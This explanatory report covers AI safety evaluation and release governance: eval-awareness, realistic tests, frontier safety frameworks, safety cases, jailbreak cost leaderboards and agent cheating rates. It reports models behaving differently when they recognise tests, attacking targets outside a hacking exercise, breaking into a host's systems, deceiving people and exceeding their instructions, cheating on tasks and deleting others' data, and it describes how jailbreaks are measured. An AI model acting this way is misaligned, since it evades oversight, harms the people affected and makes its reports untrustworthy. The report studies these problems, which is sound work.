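OpenAI found nearly the opposite. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but models did much better when given a correct description of the test's purpose and much worse when given an incorrect one. For example, a model that wrongly believes a test is about finishing a task no matter what may ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

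Anthropic's results fall between these two. When its researchers suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Mythos Preview, the model became more willing to help with harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much more stated awareness than in earlier models but "only modest behavioral effects".

These studies don't support a single correction for every score, because the effect may be large in one model and absent in its predecessor, and it can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. cheema's complaint about Mythos 5.2 is therefore fair. Anthropic published how often awareness seemed to influence a choice, but gave little indication of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much a rate of 43 percent should change their view of the results.

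### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can respond by making tests harder to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated a coding assistant's work inside an AI company to test whether models would sabotage safety research. They report that the models they tested could not reliably tell the simulated work from records of real use.

To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the final reply and had Astra write a new reply, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. Astra did something seriously objectionable, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so in 73.

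To check how realistic its simulation was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.6 Sol chose Astra's simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But Astra showed signs of being aware of the test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is better evidence than an awareness rate alone, but it can't account for awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

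Tests that replay past work also can only cover situations that have already occurred. Employees rarely ask a model to do something catastrophic, so developers still need invented scenarios to test for the rarest and worst behavior. In one such scenario, AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which the model appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not say how much this explained the attacks.

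The difference between 12 percent and 0.4 percent came from a change in the instructions. A threshold for this kind of behavior would therefore have to specify the instructions as carefully as a capability threshold specifies the token budget.

### What a test report must disclose

An outsider can repeat a test only with a full account of its conditions. AISI's March study asks for the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and notes that some organizations report them but that the practice is inconsistent. The problems with elicitation, small samples and awareness mean that a useful report needs more than this:

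- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards and training to refuse were in place
- the tasks, including their version and any that the testers left out
- the instructions, tools, internet access and feedback, and how the harness handled long records
- the budget for each attempt, with scores at several budgets if they were still rising
- the number of attempts planned and completed, the reasons for any reruns, and a confidence interval
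- the scoring rule, including whether the best or the last answer counted
- how often the model seemed to recognize the test, how the testers measured this, and what effect it had

Small details of the test conditions can affect scores. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, stopped an attempt when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and they reran any attempt in which a single response took longer than 90 minutes. A team that counted those slow attempts as failures could get lower scores from the same model.

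STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025, covers some of the test conditions that developers should report for tests of chemical and biological abilities. A standard can make omissions visible, but developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker, and published tasks can end up in the next model's training data. A developer could give an auditor the full account and publish only the parts that don't create these risks.

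Cybersecurity researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by building a test for public use. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University in China, provides eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and software that runs the models and checks the results automatically. Outsiders can repeat its tests under the same conditions. They have not yet done this for the 32-step attack. But developers can also train their models on a public test, so a regulator might use one to check that laboratories get the same results and a private test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

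## How a test result becomes a release decision

Even when tests are well documented, someone has to judge what the results mean, and at the leading companies that person is usually an employee. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's policy in 2025 left the final decision to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who had to tell the board before going ahead.

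Neither arrangement lets an outsider stop a release, though governments can apply pressure. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with customers approved one at a time.

### What counts as crossing

Before testing a model, OpenAI chooses scores that would suggest the model may have reached a new threshold. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, some of these tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it. The company also considers slower evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model and studies by outside evaluators, and then makes a "holistic judgment". It treats its own results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

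OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold as a precaution, because it couldn't rule this out. Whether a developer must show that a model is above the threshold or below it can matter as much as where the threshold is set. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 percent on a test with 100 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. A developer that waits until it is confident the model is above the threshold will add safeguards at a score of about 60 percent, while one that adds them unless it is confident the model is below the threshold will add them at about 40 percent.

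The developer must then judge whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. Its framework gives no figure for an acceptable level, so an outsider can check that the company wrote a justification but not that the model met a fixed standard.

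### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

In the best-known case, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the safeguards its policy required for models past the lower biological threshold, although it had not established that Opus 4 was past it. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that earlier models were past the threshold, but it could no longer do so for Opus 4, which had done better than its predecessors on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore added filters against a narrow range of weapons-related requests and tightened security around the model's weights.

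Anthropic added these safeguards based on its judgment of the test results, not on a single score. The threshold was the sentence about "significantly" helping people with basic technical backgrounds, and the company had to decide whether the model was still comfortably below it. The precaution had a fairly small downside. If the filters were unnecessary, they would inconvenience some legitimate biologists, but Anthropic could still sell the model.

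OpenAI took a similar approach to biology in 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company did the same for cyberattacks in 2026. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The finding was preliminary, and the company continued testing before it settled on a rating.

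The consequences were larger than in Anthropic's case because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and put its largest training run on hold.

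On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*. The Critical rating changed the conditions of the release but didn't prevent it. At first, OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

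The precaution seems to have worked as intended. OpenAI tightened its security 25 days before it was sure of the rating. Waiting until it was sure would have left a dangerous model less protected during that time.

Adding safeguards when a model might be dangerous gives no protection if nobody suspects the model. The same summer, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do, Constantin reports. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, so the safeguard no longer depends on a separate judgment about each one.

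### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On September 28, it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had been expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

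Alignment tests decided this case, whereas the decisions on Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra concerned the models' capabilities. OpenAI cancelled the new model because it had less trust that the model would use its abilities as instructed. Greater ability alone would not explain the cancellation, since OpenAI had already released a model at its highest level of cyber capability.

OpenAI described GPT-6.1's failure in words but gave no score. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, also behaved badly in some tests. The UK AI Security Institute found, for example, that it attacked targets outside a hacking exercise in about 12 percent of attempts. Without both models' scores and a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was far worse than Astra, slightly worse, or held to a stricter standard.

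Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that no private company should make this decision. The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A company in a weaker financial position might have decided differently on the same evidence, and competitors remain free to do so. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

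One cynical explanation is that OpenAI cancelled the model to make its technology look impressively dangerous. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. The motive matters less than the fact that management could have approved the release. OpenAI plans to build future versions on the same base model while it works on the failings, and it will again judge for itself whether it has fixed them.

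### From inability to control

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three main ways developers can defend a release. They can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the capability (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment).

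The usual argument for releasing a model was once that it lacked a dangerous capability, and capability tests are well suited to supporting that argument. The argument gets harder to make as models reach the top scores on those tests. To argue that Claude Mythos Preview lacked the relevant capability in AI research, Anthropic had to rely mainly on its staff's experience with the model.

OpenAI dropped the inability argument for GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability. It acknowledged that the model met the Critical threshold and pointed instead to its protections, including stricter isolation of the model during development and encryption of saved copies. This control argument holds only if the protections work, so a developer that uses it needs to test them at least as thoroughly as it tests the model's abilities.

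The alignment argument is the least developed of the three. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of real use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI explains that each method has limitations.

OpenAI now sets different requirements for each stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. Researchers must first contain a model in an isolated environment. They test its alignment before it is used more widely inside the company, then monitor its behavior closely. A public release also requires protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

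Requiring a list of activities, such as alignment testing and monitoring, is better than requiring a single check before launch, because a model can do damage long before customers get access to it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But the list doesn't specify a pass mark, so two companies could both test alignment and monitor their models, get the same results, and reach opposite decisions.

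### Changing the rules near the threshold

Early safety frameworks were firmer about when to stop. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three and found that all set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards were insufficient. Since then, Anthropic has dropped its implied promise to pause, and OpenAI has announced a rewrite of its framework.

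Besides the ambiguity of its thresholds, Anthropic's main reason for the February 2026 change was that the world might become less safe if one company paused while less careful competitors kept going. In place of the pause, it promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public roadmap of safety goals. Later versions, up to 3.4 in July, reworded the biological and AI-research thresholds but kept the basic approach.

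OpenAI's reason was that its framework had become outdated. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023, and that models are now approaching or reaching critical thresholds that were hypothetical when it was written. People who write rules for a hypothetical model will get some details wrong, and they may not notice until a real model exists.

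Critics suspect that companies move a threshold because a model is about to cross it. Stelling and colleagues give an example from xAI. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. This meant xAI could no longer be in breach of them, though the timing alone doesn't prove that it removed them because of Grok 4.

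The criticism partly applies to Anthropic too. It explained publicly why it dropped its promise, and its reasons may be good, since pausing alone could set it back a great deal and achieve little. But that promise was the most burdensome one to keep, and Anthropic dropped it when it was already hard to tell whether its models had reached the thresholds. A promise gives little reassurance if the company can withdraw it when it becomes a burden.

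Revisions can also make a framework stricter. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August checks every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin estimates that it requires about 20 percent more computing, a substantial amount for a company short of computing power.

Outsiders need to know exactly what changed in a safety framework, and why, to tell whether a revision improves it or lets the developer avoid a commitment. OpenAI has promised to publish the reasons for any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of making it. This helps, but the company could still loosen a rule, release a model under the new version, and explain the change three weeks later. A delay between publishing a looser rule and applying it would prevent this.

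### Twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI assessed what 12 developers promise in their frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent, if it didn't mention the criterion, to 100 percent, if it met the highest possible standard. A statement that a company "may consider" doing something scored lower than a promise to do it.

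The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic's overall score, for example, is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34 percent.

| Developer | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
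| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, taken from industries with decades of practice. But companies could make their frameworks much better by copying promises that already exist. A company that copied the best one on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent.

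The frameworks often did not make clear who had the final say on a release or who could veto it, and most companies described major steps, like a pause, with phrases such as "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

The risk models behind the thresholds were hard for outsiders to validate, and companies usually published no calculation showing why a threshold was set where it was. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how a model could lead to a catastrophe, and no company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

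These scores rate companies' written frameworks, not whether companies follow them. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share test results. A company could also score well with a clear threshold that is far too high. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally, but another rating, which covers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

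The assessment covers Anthropic's policy from May 2025, so it doesn't show how the February 2026 rewrite would score. A company might prefer vague wording because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to violate.

### Fixed rules and safety cases

One remedy is a rule that leaves the company no discretion, like the Cybench rule in the ransomware example. Anyone with the model and the tasks can check whether the company followed it. But the Cybench rule stopped working once leading models could solve all the tasks, and it would never have caught a model that was poor at those tasks but good at deceiving employees.

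The main alternative to promising a particular response to a particular score is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The developer states what it considers safe, breaks this down into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

For the ransomware model, the main claim might be that public access would add no more than $25 million a year in damage. Suppose tests suggest that the model would raise the break-in rate from 50 to 90 percent. With the earlier figures, this would add $40 million a year, so the safeguards must prevent at least 37.5 percent of the added damage. If testers find that they prevent 60 percent, the remaining damage is $16 million and the claim holds. The developer should also state when the argument would fail.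 If criminals found a trick that let the safeguards prevent only 30 percent, the remaining damage would be $28 million, and the developer would have to restrict access again.

A safety case can remain usable when one of its tests stops being informative. For example, the developer can replace Cybench with a harder test to estimate the break-in rate, without changing the $25 million limit. Critics can also see which number matters most, so they can dispute the 60 percent figure without rejecting the rest of the argument.

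A safety case is much harder to audit than a score. Reviewers have to check every number and ask what the developer left out, because the developer chose the evidence knowing which conclusion it wanted. Some of the best evidence may be secret, like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A long, well-organized argument can look more convincing than a single failed test, even when the argument's central estimate is a guess.

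OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It covers technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehavior. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

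A sensible approach would be to use fixed rules to add safeguards and safety cases to remove them. A high score, or a failure to rule out a dangerous capability, would automatically restrict the model, and nobody in the company could prevent this. The developer would then need a written safety case to give more people access. A poor test would usually cause an unnecessary delay, which is easier to correct than an unsafe release. The rules wouldn't catch a model whose score understated its capabilities, so some protections, such as monitoring, should apply to every frontier model regardless of its results.

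Someone other than the developer should review the safety case, or the same people would both write the argument and accept it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments support independent reviewers and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation. Those reviewers would need enough time to find mistakes. With GPT-6 Astra, they would have had four weeks between OpenAI's first warning and the release, but only two days between OpenAI's confirmation of the Critical rating and the release.

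## Pass marks for safeguards and behaviour

A safety case for a model with dangerous abilities depends on how often its safeguards fail. Nearly every model fails sometimes, because models generate text partly at random and people can phrase the same request in countless ways. A single harmful answer therefore proves much less about a chatbot than a single successful break-in proves about a model's ability to hack into networks. Testers measure a failure rate instead, such as the share of criminal requests that get a useful answer or the share of tasks on which a model cheats.

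No finite test can show that the failure rate is zero, so a pass mark has to allow some failures, and that number needs a justification. One failure in a thousand might be tolerable for bad legal advice but far too high for help with a biological weapon. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

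A plain failure rate also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed grading individual jailbreaks, much as security researchers grade software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the grade would depend on what an attacker gains from the jailbreak, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use.

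Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also rewards models for answering harmless requests, to keep them from passing by refusing everything.

### How AILuminate awards its grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, converts failure rates into five grades. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced it, lists 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, privacy, hate and specialized advice on subjects such as health. MLCommons tests each system with prompts from these categories and keeps the official prompts secret. Other AI models judge whether each answer violates a written standard.

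A system receives an overall grade and a grade for each category, based on the share of its answers that are violations. Most grades depend on how that share compares with a reference model's. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the reference combines the results of two small models that anyone can download, chosen because they do best on the benchmark among models of their size. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that 2 percent of the reference model's answers are violations.

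| Grade | Share of violating answers | With a reference of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

A chatbot with 2.5 percent violations would get a Good in this example. If better small models came out and the reference fell to 1 percent, the same chatbot would get a Fair. A relative grade like this helps customers choose between products, but "Good" means roughly "as safe as the best small models", which may or may not be safe enough.

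Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit. MLCommons calls that limit, 0.1 percent, the "current ideal goal", which is an ambition rather than a calculation of tolerable harm. A service that received 100,000 requests a day like those in the benchmark could earn an Excellent and still give almost 100 violating answers. All the failures could also fall in one category. If the 12 categories had equal numbers of prompts, that category's failure rate could be almost 1.2 percent. The separate category grades are meant to show when failures are concentrated this way.

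An Excellent grade means that the judging models flagged fewer than one answer in a thousand on this set of prompts. It applies only to the configuration that MLCommons tested, since the benchmark can grade either a bare model or a product with added filters, as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes. The grade doesn't measure whether the model could help with a serious attack if someone got past its safeguards.

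Version 1.0 also leaves out hazards that appear only in long conversations. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a study of 15 models, suggests that this gap is large, though Cisco sells security products. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.19 percent of single exchanges and 11.16 percent of longer conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74 to 24.68 percent. Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in longer conversations than in single exchanges, so testers can't multiply a single-exchange score by a standard factor to get the rate for longer conversations.

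### What it cost to break four models

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measured safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes tests of four leading models in July 2026. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 assembled at random from known techniques and 500 put together by an experienced tester. The attacks sought help in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

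Testing every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per area. They kept those that worked on at least half, and repeated this with 24 other requests. They then ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the area and counted any that worked on at least 54 (75 percent) as a universal jailbreak. The cost is an estimate of what an attacker searching at random with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

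| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The conditions were nearly identical. The limits on answer length differed, but the shortest may have cut off fewer than 0.1 percent of answers.

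The automated judge was a bigger source of error. When people checked 600 answers from trial runs, they found that the judge had missed 23.6 percent of the real failures. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and wouldn't count as universal. The judge was worst in biology, where it missed a third of the failures. So the drop in universal biological jailbreaks from the expert's attacks, from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5, isn't very reassuring.

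Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't change the ranking, which seems right. The 600 answers included 200 from earlier Claude and GPT models, and after a second review of disputed cases, none of those 200 was a real failure. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

A score of zero also doesn't rule out jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, up to about 0.3 percent of all possible attacks could still work. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks could remain. The result also describes only a single week. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June, days after its release, because of a jailbreak for cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions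 on June 30, after Anthropic dealt with the problem, and FAR.AI ran its tests about two weeks later.

### A minimum built from existing defences

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires reasonable, state-of-the-art protection, so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks can be used to reliably obtain usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI chose attacks that developers can stop with publicly described defences already running in other companies' products.

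The main strength of this approach is that a developer can't call the standard impossible, because competitors already meet it. A failure also shows that the model has a weakness its developer could have fixed with known methods. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that governments could require the standard for models they buy.

A shared minimum matters more for safeguards than for most product features, because a criminal refused by one model can try another. Some models are far below the minimum. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100 percent of attempts.

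But the best common practice may still be inadequate, and nobody derived this standard from how much harm is tolerable. The hypothetical attacker in the Carnegie Endowment's example had $50,000 to spend on a catastrophic weapon. If defeating the two strongest models really costs $14,000, that attacker could afford it. The standard also leaves out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, even though these can be more powerful, and it doesn't become stricter for more dangerous models unless FAR.AI revises it.

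FAR.AI accepts much of this and says that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. Like other tripwires, the standard can justify blocking a model but not approving one.

### From one attempt to fifty

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched on December 1, 2026, covers newer models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, runs 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private. For chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that a single attempt, made in one or several messages, gets past the safeguards.

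A real attacker can try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success *p*, and the attempts are independent of each other, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4 percent of attempts on the chemical benchmark. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51 percent. The table applies the same calculation to Gray Swan's other current results.

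| Model | Chemical, 1 attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, 1 attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

Astra looks about four times as safe as Neon against chemical misuse when each is scored on a single attempt. Over 50 attempts, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and would almost certainly succeed against Neon. After a few hundred attempts, the difference between the models would almost disappear.

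A regulator can also justify a pass mark by working backwards from the risk it will accept. Suppose it wants an attacker with 50 attempts to have at most a 1 percent chance of success. The failure rate per attempt must then be no more than about 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000, which is a seventieth of Astra's rate. Even AILuminate's limit of 0.1 percent would give that attacker about a 5 percent chance.

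### What the independence assumption hides

Suppose 14 of 1,000 attack prompts always work against a model and the other 986 never do. The average failure rate is again 1.4 percent, but an attacker's chance of success depends entirely on the prompt. Someone who sends one of the 986 useless prompts 50 times fails every time, while someone who has found a working prompt on a forum succeeds at the first attempt.

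Results from a public contest suggest that attempts to get past a model's safeguards are far from independent. In November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to models in Gray Swan's contest, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8 percent of the messages got past the safeguards. If each message had an independent 2.8 percent chance of success, almost anyone who sent 1,200 would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever did. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages. But those who succeeded did so 133 times each on average, which suggests that skill and reusing a method that works matter a great deal.

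Attackers who learn from each refusal do better than the formula predicts, but a developer that closes accounts after repeated suspicious requests may never allow a fiftieth attempt. The formula also counts a single harmful answer as success, though a serious project might need many. If it needed 20 answers and each attempt had a 1.4 percent chance of working, the attacker would need more than 1,400 attempts on average, giving the developer many chances to notice. With a universal jailbreak that works 75 percent of the time, the average would be about 27. For serious misuse, FAR.AI's measure therefore seems to reflect the danger better than the chance of a single failure does.

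The failure rate can also change after a test. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio repeatedly sends models a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly stable results over a month, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 percent to 57 percent. If developers had to meet a pass mark only on release day, they could miss a similar change in how a model responds to hazardous prompts.

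A finished product can score well even when one layer of protection is missing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of versions with different safeguards. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters that check for dangerous biology, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. Versions with all the production safeguards refused every time, so testing only the finished product would have given a perfect score. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused every request even without those filters. A pass mark for each layer would catch this kind of fault.

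### Misbehavior without an attacker

Models can also do harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by repeatedly running 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

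For this kind of failure, the number of tasks matters more than one person's persistence. An agent that cheated on 0.8 percent of the 100,000 tasks a company gave it each day would cheat 800 times a day. Most of those cases might be trivial, so a pass mark would need a much lower limit for destroying data than for cutting a corner in a report.

The measurements aren't yet precise enough for a narrow pass mark. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, but the interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be above or below a limit of 5 percent.

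A rate from one test does not carry over to another. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored 4.1 percent in a test with Gray Swan, but it took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts in peralice's experiment, far above the same limit.

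## Training compute and perplexity as substitutes for capability tests

Because a score depends so heavily on the test, some regulators and developers would rather use a number that needs no benchmark. Several laws already use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use perplexity to set shared limits.

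### Why regulators count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Say a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and it keeps them busy 40 percent of the time. Together they average 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they reach 10^25 operations after 29 days and 10^26 after 289 days. The company can therefore tell months ahead whether a law with a compute threshold will apply. Training compute is also unaffected by refused questions and memorized answers, which can distort the results of capability tests.

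In the European Union, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its serious risks, though the developer may argue that the model is an exception. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. California counts later training as well as the original run. It requires developers of frontier models to publish information about them and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

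### Who a compute threshold spares

Defenders of these thresholds usually argue that they leave small developers alone. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the company in the example would spend about $14 million to reach 10^25 operations and $139 million to reach 10^26. A university laboratory with a budget of $1 million can therefore ignore both laws without testing its model. Under a capability threshold, it would have to test the model to find out whether it was covered.

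A lower compute threshold covers more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that it could burden smaller developers and so give better-funded laboratories an advantage. Sacks said the leading models used around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

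Since June, Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only for large developers. This answers much of the objection that a low threshold would burden small companies, because a revenue test can exempt them. However, a small company with an unusually efficient training method could build a dangerous model and have no duties.

### When better methods need less compute

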